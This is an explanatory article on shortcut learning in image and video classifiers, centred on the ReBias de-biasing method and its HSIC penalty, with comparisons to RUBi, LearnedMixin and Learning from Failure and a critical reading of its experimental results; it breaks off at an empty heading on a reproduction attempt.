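# ReBias and the study of shortcut cues at NAVER AI Lab

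## Shortcut cues and the problem the two papers address

Many photographs of frogs show the animal in a swamp. A neural network (a program whose parameters are fitted to labelled examples) can therefore reach high accuracy by labelling any picture of a swamp "frog", while learning little about frogs themselves. The problem goes unnoticed until the network is given a picture of a frog in a different setting. Researchers call this shortcut learning, and they have also found it in medical imaging and language tasks.

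Two papers by researchers at NAVER, the South Korean internet company, study this problem. *Learning De-biased Representations with Biased Representations* (2020), which appeared at the machine-learning conference ICML, is the source of the frog example. It presents ReBias, a training method intended to let a network trained on pictures full of swamps still recognise a frog against the sky. The paper lists Hyojin Bahng under Korea University, Jaegul Choo under the Graduate School of AI at KAIST, and Sanghyuk Chun, Sangdoo Yun and Seong Joon Oh under Clova AI Research, NAVER Corp. *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?* (2021), which appeared at the ICLR conference in 2022, examines which cue a deep neural network (DNN) adopts when several cues predict the label equally well. It offers no remedy. Luca Scimeca and Michael Poli wrote it with Oh, Chun and Yun, and all five are listed under NAVER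 AI Lab, NAVER Corp.

### Why a random split hides the shortcut

Researchers usually test a classifier by randomly splitting a set of labelled pictures, training on one part and measuring accuracy on the other. Both parts then follow the same distribution. If nine in ten frogs in the training pictures sit in swamps, about nine in ten in the test pictures do too, so a classifier that detects swamps instead of frogs still scores almost as well.

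A toy experiment in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) shows how a standard test can completely hide a shortcut. A small fully connected network was trained to tell stars from moons. In the training images, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network easily classified new images with the same arrangement but performed at chance when the positions changed, because it had learned location. At least two other rules would also have fitted the data, one based on shape and one based on counting white pixels, since the moons were smaller. All these rules work on images from the original distribution, so telling them apart requires an out-of-distribution test, in which the images differ systematically from the training images. A footnote in the review adds that a convolutional network,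 which applies the same small filters at every position, could not have used this shortcut. Architecture therefore limits which cues a network can use, and ReBias depends on that fact.

Geirhos and colleagues describe a classifier that detected pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to identify the hospital, for instance from a metal token visible on the scan, and based its predictions largely on that hospital's pneumonia rate. Larger datasets do not reliably help, because systematic biases persist even in very large and varied ones. The problem is still current. *Invisible Shortcuts* (2026) examines how JPEG compression artefacts in large general-purpose training sets can interfere with foundation models, and *When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026) deals with robot policies that follow a visual cue instead of the instruction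 they receive.

### Signal, bias cue and shortcut

Bahng and colleagues write $X$ for the input, $Y$ for the label, and divide the cues in $X$ into two groups. A signal $S$ is a cue essential to the label, such as the shape of a frog. A bias cue $B$ correlates with the label in the data but is not essential to it, such as the swamp. Intervention separates the two: if someone moves the frog to a desert, it remains a frog, so changing $B$ should leave $Y$ alone. The paper also assumes that

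$$p(Y \mid X) = \int p(Y \mid S, B)\, p(S, B \mid X),$$

which means that whatever in the picture bears on the label does so through $S$ and $B$.

A shortcut is a bias cue that a trained network relies on, so the swamp is a bias cue whatever the network does, but a shortcut only for a network that uses it. A later survey, *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), also distinguishes a correlation in the data from a model's use of it. It adds that the task determines which cues are essential. For someone who wants to classify habitats, the background is the signal and the animal is the distraction. The survey also separates correlations that exist in the world (waterbirds live near water) from those that come from how people collected the data, as when a photographer's signature appears only on the pictures of one class. The correlation between frogs and swamps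 exists in the world, so even a fair sample of frog photographs would contain it.

Bahng and colleagues distinguish three learning scenarios by how the joint distribution $p(S,B,Y)$ changes between training (tr) and test (te).

| Scenario | Condition | Training pictures | Test pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-distribution | $p(S,B,Y)$ is the same in training and test | a random part of one collection | the rest of that collection |
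| Cross-domain | the joint distributions differ, and $p(B^{tr}) \neq p(B^{te})$ | frogs and birds, both in the wilderness | frogs and birds, both indoors |
| Cross-bias | $B^{tr}$ and $Y^{tr}$ are dependent, and $p(B^{tr},Y^{tr}) \neq p(B^{te},Y^{te})$, while $p(B^{tr}) = p(B^{te})$ | frogs in swamps, birds in the sky | frogs in the sky, birds in swamps |

The last condition in the cross-bias row, equal $p(B)$, means that the test set has the same backgrounds in the same proportions as the training set, and only their pairing with the labels differs. If a network fails on this test set, the cause cannot be that swamps were unfamiliar. ReBias aims for cross-bias generalisation, which means performing well under such a change of pairing.

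### Texture and the receptive field

The bias that motivated ReBias is texture, which is harder to name and point to than a swamp. The idea of a receptive field helps explain why researchers came to suspect it. Each unit in a convolutional network depends on only one region of the input image, which *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2017) defines as the unit's receptive field. Stacking more layers enlarges the field step by step, and sub-sampling between layers multiplies its size. Pixels near the centre have the most influence, so the effective region is smaller than the theoretical one. A unit with a field a few dozen pixels wide can respond to fur or scales, but the outline of a whole animal usually does not fit inside it.

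Brendel and Bethge (2019), in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, tested how well a classifier can do using only such small patches. They took ResNet-50, a standard image network, and replaced many of its 3×3 filters with 1×1 filters to limit each unit's receptive field to a chosen width. These networks, called BagNets, average the evidence from all patches and ignore how the patches are arranged. On ImageNet, a large benchmark of labelled photographs, BagNets with patches 33 pixels wide reached 87.6% top-5 accuracy, meaning that the right class was among the network's five best guesses for 87.6% of images. Patches of 17 pixels gave 80.5%, level with AlexNet, a well-known network from 2012. Local detail is therefore enough to do well on ImageNet, though this result alone does not prove that ordinary networks rely only on local detail.

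Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, tested that directly with images in which shape and texture conflicted. They used style transfer to give one object the texture of another, for example a cat with elephant skin, and made 1,280 such images in 16 categories. People and networks then classified them. When people's answers matched either the shape or the texture, they matched the shape 95.9% of the time. The figure was 22.1% for ResNet-50 and ranged from 17.2% to 42.9% for three other networks.

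The same group then built Stylised ImageNet. They replaced the texture of each ImageNet picture with the style of a painting picked at random from a collection of 79,434, so that texture no longer predicted the class but the overall shape mostly survived. A BagNet with 9-pixel patches reaches 70.0% top-5 accuracy on ordinary ImageNet, but only 10.0% when trained and tested on the stylised version. An unrestricted ResNet-50 trained on the stylised version went by shape in 81% of the conflict decisions. The 81% figure matters most for ReBias because it shows that the architecture could use shape all along, but ordinary training had not made use of that ability. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) later challenged the texture finding and concluded that such networks rely mainly on local shape.

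The 2020 review by Geirhos and colleagues grouped texture bias, the hospital token and many other failures together as shortcut learning. It attributes a network's choice of solution to its architecture, training data, loss function (the quantity that training minimises) and optimisation. It also calls for more out-of-distribution testing and for research into what makes one solution easier to learn than another. ReBias changes the loss function. Scimeca and colleagues study what makes a solution easier to learn, using training data in which every cue under study predicts the label perfectly. They cite the review and list cross-bias generalisation among earlier set-ups similar to their own.

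### What the earlier remedies require

Bahng and colleagues sort existing remedies by what each requires one to know about $B$. This is sensible, since most of the methods work when their requirement holds.

The most demanding requirement is an algorithm that separates $B$ from $S$. With one, a practitioner could remove the background information from every picture before training. Nobody can cleanly separate texture this way, and the concepts themselves overlap. For example, the paper's frog signals include the skin pattern, which is a texture.

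Another route is to produce new data in which $B$ and $Y$ are independent. One can photograph birds in swamps, which is expensive, or generate pictures, as Stylised ImageNet does. Bahng and colleagues object that a generator needs a bias type fixed in advance, which may be the wrong one, and that its pictures may lack realism. The first objection is harder to answer. The second has some support, since a ResNet-50 trained only on stylised pictures got 60.18% of ordinary ImageNet images right at the first guess, against 76.13% for the standard network. But Geirhos and colleagues largely removed that loss of accuracy by training on both sets together and then fine-tuning on the ordinary one, which gave 76.72%.

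A third group of methods needs to know $B$ for each input, from a label or a predictor. Fairness researchers often have this information. For a hiring model that might use gender, for example, the applicants' genders are on file. A regulariser (an extra penalty in the loss) can then push the model's output $f(X)$ towards independence from $B$, or towards independence from $B$ among people with the same true label $Y$. Texture has no such labels, and creating them would require listing all possible textures or finding a numerical description that covers them all.

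HEX, the method of Wang, He and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Robust Representations by Projecting Superficial Statistics Out*, substitutes a fixed measure of texture for the missing labels. The measure is the grey-level co-occurrence matrix, which counts how often a pixel of one grey level has a neighbour of another. It records fine-grained pattern and almost nothing about layout. Wang and colleagues made a trainable version of it and ran it beside the main network. Let $F_A$ be the final outputs computed from the image and texture representations together, and $F_G$ the outputs from texture alone. Training then uses

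$$F_L = \left(I - F_G (F_G^{\top} F_G)^{-1} F_G^{\top}\right) F_A,$$

the part of $F_A$ that $F_G$ cannot linearly explain. At test time zeros replace the texture input. In a check on digits from four datasets, a simple classifier working from the matrix features identified the source dataset 73.8% of the time but the digit only 16.1% of the time, where guessing would give 10%. So the measure does isolate surface pattern fairly well. The weakness is that HEX can project out only what the matrix captures, and a matrix of grey levels will miss a bias that lies in colour.

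The remaining approach requires a model that is itself biased. It developed largely in language tasks, where such models are easy to make. In visual question answering, a system receives a picture and a question about it, and most questions about the colour of a banana have the answer "yellow". *RUBi* (Cadene, Dancette and colleagues, 2019) reports that a model given only the question gets about 44% of answers right on one widely used dataset. The method attaches such a question-only branch to the main model during training. The branch outputs a mask, a number between 0 and 1 for each possible answer, which multiplies the main model's scores before the loss is computed. For a yellow banana, this raises the score of "yellow" from 0.8 to 0.94 and cuts the loss from 0.22 to 0.06, so the main model learns little from the example. For a green banana, the loss rises from 0.69 to 1.20. The branch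 is removed after training. On a test set with deliberately altered answer frequencies, the method raised accuracy from 38.46% to 47.11%.

LearnedMixin, from Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer (2019), in *Don't Take the Easy Way Out*, trains the biased model first and then joins its predicted probabilities $b$ to the main model's probabilities $p$:

$$\hat{p} = \mathrm{softmax}\left(\log p + g(x)\log b\right).$$

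Here softmax turns the scores back into probabilities. The loss is computed on $\hat{p}$ and trains only the main model and the weight $g(x)$. When the biased model already predicts the right answer, the main model has little left to learn from that example. At test time, the main model is used alone. The weight $g(x)$ sets how much the biased model's prediction counts for each input. In a synthetic three-class test with the weight fixed at 1, the main model learned to cancel the biased model's errors in advance. It gave the class that the bias pointed to a probability of 22.5%, where an unbiased model would give a third. With a learned weight, the figure was 34.5%. The learned weight can also fall to zero, which removes the protection against bias, so a variant called LearnedMixin+H adds an entropy penalty that keeps the biased model's contribution from becoming uniform across the classes.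 Clark and colleagues acknowledge that they had to tune this penalty on the test set.

Texture suits this last approach much better than the others. The approach needs no list of textures or texture labels, because a network with small receptive fields can detect little besides texture, and such a network is easy to build. Bahng and colleagues call a family of these networks a bias-characterising model class, $G$. Like RUBi and LearnedMixin, they use a biased model, but they leave the main model's predictions unchanged and add a penalty to its loss for statistical dependence between the two models' features.

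## How ReBias trains a network to differ from a biased one

ReBias trains the main network, $f$, which a practitioner wants to use, alongside a biased network, $g$, from the class $G$. Both learn the task, while the dependence penalty pushes $f$ to differ from $g$.

### The class of biased networks

Bahng and colleagues place two conditions on $G$. The recall condition requires that for every joint distribution of $B$ and $X$, some $g \in G$ satisfies $g(X) \approx p(B \mid X)$, so at least one network in the class can detect the bias cue. The precision condition requires every $g \in G$ to satisfy $g(X) \perp S \mid B$, which means that once $B$ is known, the output of $g$ carries no further information about the signal. If recall fails, $f$ can rely, without penalty, on a part of the bias that no $g$ detects. If precision fails, the penalty also discourages $f$ from using part of the signal.

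The paper applies the idea to three tasks. One uses Biased MNIST, a set of handwritten digits in which each digit usually appears on a particular background colour. Chakraborty and Das (2021), who tried to reproduce the work in *RC2020 Report*, describe the two networks for this task as identical except for the size of their kernels (convolutional filters).

| Task | Main network $f$ | Biased network $g$ | What $g$ mostly misses |
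|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured digits | four convolutional layers, 7×7 kernels | the same layers, 1×1 kernels | shape, since each unit receives one pixel |
| Photographs | ResNet18, receptive field 435 pixels | BagNet18, receptive field 43 pixels | the outline of a large object |
| Actions in video | 3D-ResNet18, filters spanning several frames | 2D-ResNet18, filters within one frame | movement |

In the video task, the bias cue is whatever a single frame shows. A network can label a clip "playing basketball" because it contains a basketball court, without using the players' movements.

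The conditions hold quite well for the digits, where a 1×1 kernel can detect colour but not the shape of a stroke. They hold less well for photographs. A patch 43 pixels wide can contain frog skin, which the paper counts as a signal, so BagNet18 violates the precision condition.

### Measuring dependence with HSIC

Ordinary covariance would be too weak a measure. If $U$ is a standard normal variable and $V = U^2$, their covariance is zero even though $U$ determines $V$ completely. The Hilbert-Schmidt Independence Criterion (HSIC) catches such cases with the help of a kernel function, which scores how similar two values are (and has nothing to do with the filters above). ReBias uses the radial basis function (RBF) kernel,

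$$k(u,u') = \exp\left(-\frac{\lVert u-u'\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right),$$

which equals 1 for identical values and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The kernel implicitly turns each value into an infinite list of features. HSIC is, roughly, the sum of the squared covariances between every feature of $U$ and every feature of $V$. With RBF kernels it is zero exactly when $U$ and $V$ are independent. A linear kernel, as *Supervised Feature Selection via Dependence Estimation* (2007) points out, would restrict HSIC to second-order dependence and so miss the example of $U$ and $U^2$.

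Training works on small batches of examples, so ReBias has to estimate HSIC from $m$ examples at a time. Let $\tilde U$ be the $m \times m$ table of similarities $k(u_i,u_j)$ with zeros on the diagonal, and $\tilde V$ the same table for $V$. The estimator is

$$\mathrm{HSIC}_1(U,V) = \frac{1}{m(m-3)}\left[\mathrm{tr}(\tilde U \tilde V^{\top}) + \frac{\mathbf 1^{\top}\tilde U\mathbf 1\;\mathbf 1^{\top}\tilde V\mathbf 1}{(m-1)(m-2)} - \frac{2}{m-2}\,\mathbf 1^{\top}\tilde U\tilde V^{\top}\mathbf 1\right].$$

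The trace multiplies each pair of pictures' similarity under $f$ by their similarity under $g$ and adds up the products. It is large when pairs that are similar under $f$ are also similar under $g$. The remaining terms correct for the general level of similarity in the batch. *Post-selection inference with HSIC-Lasso* (2020) gives the systematic error of a simpler estimator as order $1/m$, while the version above has none. ReBias uses batches of 256 for digits and 128 for photographs or videos. In the code that Bahng and colleagues released, the default width $\sigma$ for photographs is the median distance between pairs of training examples, which the program recomputes every epoch (one pass through the training data).

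### The training loop

Write $\mathcal L(f)$ and $\mathcal L(g)$ for the two networks' task losses, here the usual cross-entropy loss for classification. The objective is

$$\min_{f \in F}\;\max_{g \in G}\;\; \mathcal L(f) - \mathcal L(g) + \lambda\,\mathrm{HSIC}_1(f(X),g(X)),$$

where $F$ is the family of main networks. For each batch, the algorithm takes two steps:

1. Hold $g$ fixed and update $f$ to lower $\mathcal L(f) + \lambda\,\mathrm{HSIC}_1(f(X),g(X))$.
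2. Hold $f$ fixed and update $g$ to lower $\mathcal L(g) - \lambda_g\,\mathrm{HSIC}_1(f(X),g(X))$.

Both weights, $\lambda$ and $\lambda_g$, are 1 in all the experiments. Setting them to zero gives two separately trained networks with no de-biasing.

HSIC has opposite signs in the two steps, so the step for $f$ reduces the dependence between $f$ and $g$, while the step for $g$ increases it. As $f$ moves away, $g$ follows. This approximates comparing $f$ with the whole class $G$ by finding the member of $G$ on which $f$ depends most. The task loss in the step for $g$ keeps $g$ tied to cues that predict the label. The step for $f$ also needs a task loss, because a network with a constant output is independent of everything and would satisfy the penalty perfectly.

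An earlier draft of the paper, with a somewhat different penalty, tested whether $g$ needs to be updated during training. On coloured digits whose colours no longer predicted the label, $f$ reached 44.7% accuracy when trained against one fixed biased network, 58.1% against several fixed ones and 74.9% against one that training kept updating, so a single fixed network evidently represents the class of biased networks poorly.

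*Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a textbook that Seong Joon Oh of the ReBias team co-wrote, describes the process as a chase that ends when $f$ leaves $G$. Any network in $G$ has an equivalent in $F$, because padding a small kernel with zeros turns it into a large one. But some networks in $F$ have no equivalent in $G$, so no $g$ can match $f$ once $f$ relies on global shape. This description is helpful but a little generous to the method, since $f$ can also leave $G$ by combining shape with texture.

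### What independence means for a pair of functions

Independence is a property of random variables, and it is not obvious what it implies about two networks. Bahng and colleagues answer this fully only for linear maps. In their Lemma 1, the input $X$ is Gaussian with covariance matrix $\Sigma$, and the two models are $f(x) = Mx + a$ and $g(x) = Nx + b$. Then

$$f(X) \perp g(X) \iff \ker(M)^{\perp} \perp_{\Sigma} \ker(N)^{\perp},$$

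where $\perp_\Sigma$ means orthogonal under the inner product $\langle r,s\rangle_\Sigma = r^{\top}\Sigma s$. The kernel $\ker(M)$, in yet another sense of the word, contains the directions in which the input can change without affecting $f$. Its orthogonal complement contains the directions to which $f$ responds.

The lemma follows because the outputs are jointly Gaussian, so they are independent exactly when their covariance $M\Sigma N^{\top}$ is zero. The covariance is zero when $\langle M^{\top}v, N^{\top}w\rangle_\Sigma = 0$ for all vectors $v$ and $w$. This is the stated orthogonality, because the vectors $M^{\top}v$ make up $\ker(M)^{\perp}$. If each model has a single output, the lemma reduces to the orthogonality of two weight vectors under $\Sigma$.

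The ReBias paper has no complete theory for non-linear networks and calls the question open. It offers an argument about pairs of pictures, based on the simpler HSIC estimator. With $g$ fixed, each pair contributes the product of the two networks' centred similarities to HSIC. If $g$ represents two pictures as more alike than average, lowering HSIC therefore pushes $f$ to represent them as less alike. If $g$ separates them, lowering HSIC draws them together in $f$. When $g$ groups pictures by background, this has the intended effect of moving a frog in a swamp away from a bird in a swamp and closer to a frog against the sky.

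A toy experiment also tested ReBias on three classes of inputs, each with one coordinate for $B$ and one for $S$. The training data were completely biased. An ordinary small network reached 55% accuracy on de-biased test data. ReBias raised this to 89%, with $G$ consisting of networks that received only the $B$ coordinate. The result shows that the penalty can change which cue a network adopts when the training data alone do not determine the choice. The setup is the most favourable case possible, because the experimenters could give $g$ only the bias cue.

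### The conflict between independence and accuracy

In the cross-bias setting, $B$ and $Y$ are dependent in the training data. If $f$ predicts $Y$ perfectly and $g$ detects $B$ perfectly, then $f$ and $g$ must also be dependent, whatever cue $f$ uses.

An example that is not from the paper shows how much this can reduce accuracy. Let $B$ and $S$ be jointly Gaussian with mean zero, unit variance and correlation 0.9. The label is "frog" when $S$ is positive and "bird" otherwise, and $g(X) = B$. The ideal model is $f = S$, but its covariance with $g$ is 0.9, so the two are not independent even though $f$ does not use $B$. The model $f = S - 0.9B$ has covariance $0.9 - 0.9 = 0$ with $g$, so it is independent of $g$ by Lemma 1. The table lists the accuracy of each rule when a positive value means "frog".

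| Rule | Covariance with $g$ in training | Accuracy at correlation 0.9 | Accuracy when $B$ and $S$ are independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| $S$ | 0.9 | 100% | 100% |
| $S - 0.9B$ | 0 | 64% | 77% |
| $B$ | 1 | 86% | 50% |

The independent rule is worse than the ideal one on both kinds of data. It still gives the background a negative weight, so moving the frog to a desert could change its answer. The paper's definition of a bias cue calls for answers that don't change under interventions on $B$, and independence on the training data doesn't guarantee that.

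The pairwise argument has the same problem. $g$ represents two frogs in swamps similarly, so the penalty pushes them apart in $f$, while the task loss pulls them together. It represents a frog in a swamp and a bird in the sky differently, so the penalty pulls them together, while the task loss pushes them apart. If nine in ten frogs are in swamps and nine in ten birds are in the sky, the two terms conflict on 82% of randomly chosen pairs ($0.9^2 + 0.1^2$).

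An earlier draft of the ReBias paper warned that removing the bias often raises the task loss, and it penalised dependence within each class, aiming at $f(X) \perp B \mid Y$. An accurate $f$ can satisfy this condition. On the coloured digits, the draft's within-class penalty gave 74.9% accuracy where colour no longer predicted the digit, against 22.0% for the same penalty without the split by class. But if every frog in the training set is in a swamp, $B$ does not vary within the class, so any $f$ satisfies the condition for that class. The published algorithm uses plain HSIC instead.

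De Moura Matos, Sad Saoud and colleagues (2026), in *Bias In, Bias Out?*, make a related point about mutual information, another measure of dependence. Their method removes units from a trained network to find a less biased subnetwork. On biased training data, they note, any accurate model's predictions share a lot of information with the bias label, so they propose measuring this information only on bias-conflicting samples, which break the usual correlation. This works best with many classes. With ten digits, a conflicting example can have any of nine colours, so little dependence remains. If the only classes are frogs and birds, every conflicting frog is in the sky and every conflicting bird is in a swamp, so the background still determines the class. The proposal also requires knowing which samples conflict, information that ReBias does not have.

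Bahng and colleagues reply that HSIC is only a regulariser added to the task loss, and that $G$ need not be perfect. The network can keep a cue that $g$ also captures if dropping it would reduce accuracy too much. This is reasonable. In the example above, $S$ has a slightly lower covariance with $g$ than $B$ does, so a mild penalty would favour $S$ if the two rules fit the training data about equally well. Real networks have more room to differ from $g$, because ReBias compares features and not just answers, and a digit's features can record its slant or thickness, which have little to do with colour. But the reply weakens the theory, since Lemma 1 describes complete independence, which an accurate network cannot reach on such data, and how close training should get to it depends on $\lambda$.

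### Letting a network find the bias

ReBias needs no bias labels, but designing $G$ requires knowing the bias well. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* lists this among the method's assumptions. The bias must also be "myopic", such as texture in an image or single words in a text, and there must be a way to restrict a family of models to it. Many biases do not meet these conditions. In a collection of celebrity portraits, for example, networks use a person's gender to predict hair colour, and no obvious architecture can detect gender but not hair.

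In *Learning from Failure*, Nam, Cha and colleagues (2020) replaced the architectural restriction with an assumption about the order of learning. They trained networks on coloured digits, with 99% of the examples pairing each digit with its usual colour, then tested them on data without that pairing. A network trained to recognise the digit reached 50.34% accuracy, compared with 96.41% after training on unbiased data. A network trained to recognise the colour reached 99.97%, so the pairing barely affected it. They concluded that a bias cue harms a network only when it is easier to learn than the intended cue. In those cases, the loss fell quickly on examples that fit the bias but at first rose on examples that conflicted with it.

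Their method trains two networks at the same time, $f_B$ to be biased and $f_D$ to be de-biased. Both can have the same architecture. The biased network uses the generalised cross-entropy loss

$$\mathrm{GCE}(p,y) = \frac{1-p_y^{\,q}}{q}, \qquad 0 < q \le 1,$$

where $p_y$ is the probability it gives to the correct label. The gradient equals the ordinary cross-entropy gradient multiplied by $p_y^{\,q}$. Examples that $f_B$ already gets right therefore have the most influence on its training, which reinforces whatever it learned first. The other network trains with ordinary cross-entropy (CE), but each example has the weight

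$$W(x) = \frac{\mathrm{CE}(f_B(x),y)}{\mathrm{CE}(f_B(x),y)+\mathrm{CE}(f_D(x),y)}.$$

With invented numbers, if an image of a frog in a swamp has a loss of 0.1 under $f_B$ and 0.9 under $f_D$, its weight is 0.1. An image of a frog in the sky with losses of 3 and 1 has a weight of 0.75. So $f_D$ learns mainly from the examples that $f_B$ gets wrong.

The special loss is essential. On the coloured digits, the full method reached 74.01%, but only 49.90% when $f_B$ used ordinary cross-entropy, because $f_B$ then partly learned the digits as well. Nam and colleagues also compared their method, Learning from Failure, with ReBias on photographs of six actions, such as climbing. The training pictures show the actions in typical places, and the test pictures show them in unusual ones. Learning from Failure averaged 62.98%, ReBias 59.74%, and a network with no de-biasing 51.85%. The lead over ReBias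 is modest, given that results varied by a few points between runs.

The method fails when its assumption about learning order is wrong. If the task is to classify colour and the digit is the distraction, $f_B$ learns colour first, and the weights then steer $f_D$ away from the cue it needs. No algorithm can tell from the training data alone which cue is the intended one. A person still has to judge whether the easy cue is the unwanted one, though this is much less demanding than designing a suitable $G$.

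Many later methods also use an auxiliary network to find the bias. *VB-Mitigator* (Sarridis, Koutlis and colleagues, 2025) collects several of them in one software framework. Just Train Twice gives extra weight to examples that a first model misclassifies, and Debiasing Alternate Networks trains the main and auxiliary networks in turn. FLAC-B is closer to ReBias because it penalises information shared between the main model's representation and a biased model's features, but its biased model is an ordinary network trained on the same data. *Learning Debiased Classifier with Biased Committee* uses a group of classifiers instead of one and gives large weights to examples that are hard for the group to classify. De Moura Matos and colleagues have a variant for data without bias labels, which uses the predictions of a network trained for one epoch as the missing labels.

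Methods that reweight examples need at least some that conflict with the bias. Nam and colleagues state this assumption and consider it realistic. When every training example follows the bias, these methods have nothing to emphasise. *BiasEdit* (2026) tested earlier de-biasing methods on such data and found that their accuracy on conflicting test images was often below random guessing. It edits the training images to create conflicting examples. The HSIC penalty can be computed without any conflicting examples, as in the toy experiment, where the training data contained none.

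## What the ReBias experiments and their reproduction found

Bahng and colleagues began with digits whose colours they could set, because data in which the bias cue no longer predicts the label are hard to find. They then moved to photographs and videos, where they had much less control over the bias. Their scores are averages over three training runs.

### Coloured digits

Biased MNIST starts from MNIST, a standard collection with 60,000 training images of handwritten digits. Bahng and colleagues chose ten colours, one for each digit. They gave each training image the background colour of its digit with probability ρ, and one of the other nine colours otherwise. Colour predicts the digit perfectly at ρ = 1 and no better than chance at ρ = 0.1. The experiments used four values of ρ from 0.99 to 0.999. At 0.999, about 60 training images have a mismatched colour, which is less than one for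 each of the 90 possible mismatched pairs of digit and colour.

For the unbiased test, they coloured the backgrounds at random. The table gives accuracy on that test in per cent.

| ρ | Training digits that break the rule | Vanilla | RUBi | LearnedMixin | ReBias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.999 | about 60 | 10.4 | 13.7 | 12.1 | 22.7 |
| 0.997 | about 180 | 33.4 | 43.0 | 50.2 | 64.2 |
| 0.995 | about 300 | 72.1 | 90.4 | 78.2 | 76.0 |
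| 0.990 | about 600 | 89.1 | 93.6 | 88.3 | 88.1 |
| Average | | 51.2 | 60.2 | 57.2 | 62.7 |

The vanilla network scored 100% at every ρ when the test digits followed the training colours, so an ordinary test would have revealed no problem. When the test digits are coloured at random, one in ten still gets its usual colour, and a network that detects only colour classifies only those correctly. Of the remaining digits, ReBias recognises about 14% at ρ = 0.999 and the vanilla network almost none. At ρ = 0.997, ReBias recognises about 60% and the vanilla network about 26%.

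ReBias helps most when counterexamples are scarcest. RUBi does better when there are 300 or more counterexamples, and at a bias level of 0.990 ReBias scores a point below the vanilla network. ReBias's average lead over RUBi comes entirely from the two most biased settings.

ReBias kept its 100% accuracy on digits with the usual colours, while LearnedMixin averaged 15.2%. At ρ = 0.999, LearnedMixin's accuracy on that test was 2.9%, far below chance, so its main network had apparently learned to avoid whatever answer the colour suggested. HEX averaged 18.0% on the unbiased test, which is unsurprising because it measures texture in greyscale and the bias is in colour.

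Bahng and colleagues also plotted HSIC during training at ρ = 0.997. As HSIC fell, unbiased accuracy rose above 60%. This fits their explanation, but many quantities change steadily during training, so the comparison with the vanilla network is better evidence.

The choice of optimiser (the rule that turns gradients into parameter updates) also matters a good deal. The appendix compares the widely used Adam with AdamP, which Chun, Yun and Oh of the ReBias team helped to develop. AdamP raised the average unbiased accuracy of ReBias from 61.9% to 68.0%, a gain about half the size of ReBias's gain over the vanilla network. The comparison does not include a vanilla network trained with AdamP, so it is unclear whether AdamP helps ReBias in particular or training on these digits in general.

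### Photographs and texture clusters

For photographs, Bahng and colleagues built 9-Class ImageNet, a subset of ImageNet with nine broad classes such as dog, bird and fish. These images have no texture labels, so the researchers made a substitute. They passed each image through an early layer of VGG16, an older image network, and recorded which of the layer's features tended to occur together, regardless of position. They then used a clustering algorithm to sort the images into nine groups based on these records. One group has mostly watery textures and contains many turtles, fish and birds.

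For each texture cluster $c$ and class $y$, they computed

$$A_{c,y} = \frac{\text{correctly classified images in } (c,y)}{\text{all images in } (c,y)}$$

and averaged it over all combinations with more than ten images. They did this for three separate clusterings. The average gives a rare combination, such as a crab on grass, the same weight as a common one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a network gets 285 of 300 crabs on sand right and 12 of 20 crabs on grass. Ordinary accuracy is 93%, but the average of the two combinations is 77.5%.

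The ReBias experiments also used two existing test sets, ImageNet-A and ImageNet-C. ImageNet-A contains web photographs that a ResNet-50 misclassifies, often because of the background. For example, the network labels a bee on a hummingbird feeder "hummingbird". ImageNet-C applies 15 kinds of corruption, including blur and noise, at five strengths.

| Training | Ordinary accuracy | Unbiased accuracy (proxy) | ImageNet-A | ImageNet-C |
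|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vanilla ResNet18 | 90.8 | 88.8 | 24.9 | 54.2 |
| BagNet18, the biased network | 67.7 | 65.9 | 18.8 | 31.7 |
| ResNet18 with added stylised images | 88.4 | 86.6 | 24.6 | 61.1 |
| RUBi | 90.5 | 88.6 | 27.7 | 53.7 |
| ReBias | 91.9 | 90.5 | 29.6 | 57.5 |

ReBias has the best score in every column except the last, where training on stylised images scores highest. But its 1.7-point gain in unbiased accuracy over the vanilla network is equal to the standard error of its own score (the vanilla network's is 0.6), and three runs cannot establish a difference that small. The appendix also lists an unbiased accuracy of 92.6% for ReBias with the same optimiser, Adam, so the two ReBias scores differ by more than the ReBias and vanilla scores do. The 4.7-point gain on ImageNet-A is better supported, with standard errors of 1.1 and 1.6.

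It is also doubtful that the proxy measures reliance on texture. BagNet18 relies almost entirely on small patches, so rare textures should reduce its accuracy more than that of the other networks. Yet its accuracy is only 1.8 points lower on the proxy than on the ordinary measure, a slightly smaller drop than the vanilla network's 2.0.

Another analysis in the appendix has a similar problem. In four of the nine classes (dog, cat, bird and monkey), a single texture cluster holds more than 30% of the images. The vanilla network averaged 90.6% accuracy on these classes and 86.3% on the other five, a gap that Bahng and colleagues took as a sign of texture bias. With ReBias the figures were 94.8% and 90.4%, which they described as similar and as evidence that the method overcomes the bias. Accuracy did rise in both groups, but the gap went from 4.3 points to 4.4. The analysis therefore supports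 the claim that ReBias makes a better classifier, but not that it reduces dependence on texture.

### Actions without their usual setting

The video experiment has the most natural unbiased test. Bahng and colleagues trained models on ten classes from Kinetics, a large set of action videos where, for example, surfers appear on the ocean. They tested the models on the same ten classes in Mimetics, where mime artists perform the actions without the usual setting or objects.

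The vanilla network, which can detect movement, scored 54.5% on Kinetics but only 18.9% on Mimetics. Guessing would give 10%. The biased network, which treats frames separately, scored 18.4% on Mimetics, so the vanilla network had evidently gained little from detecting movement. ReBias raised the vanilla network's two scores to 55.8% and 22.4%. The gain of 3.5 points on Mimetics is probably real, since the standard errors there are 0.4 for the vanilla network and 1.3 for ReBias, but it is small next to the remaining drop of 33 points between the two datasets.

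In this experiment, ReBias applied the HSIC penalty to the networks' final scores for each class, because this made training more stable than using their features. RUBi and LearnedMixin failed at the task, scoring only 22.4% and 12.3% on Kinetics itself. Bahng and colleagues suggest that these methods didn't converge because the task was too difficult. That is plausible, but it means the methods' low Mimetics scores are weak evidence of how well they remove bias.

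### The reproduction attempt

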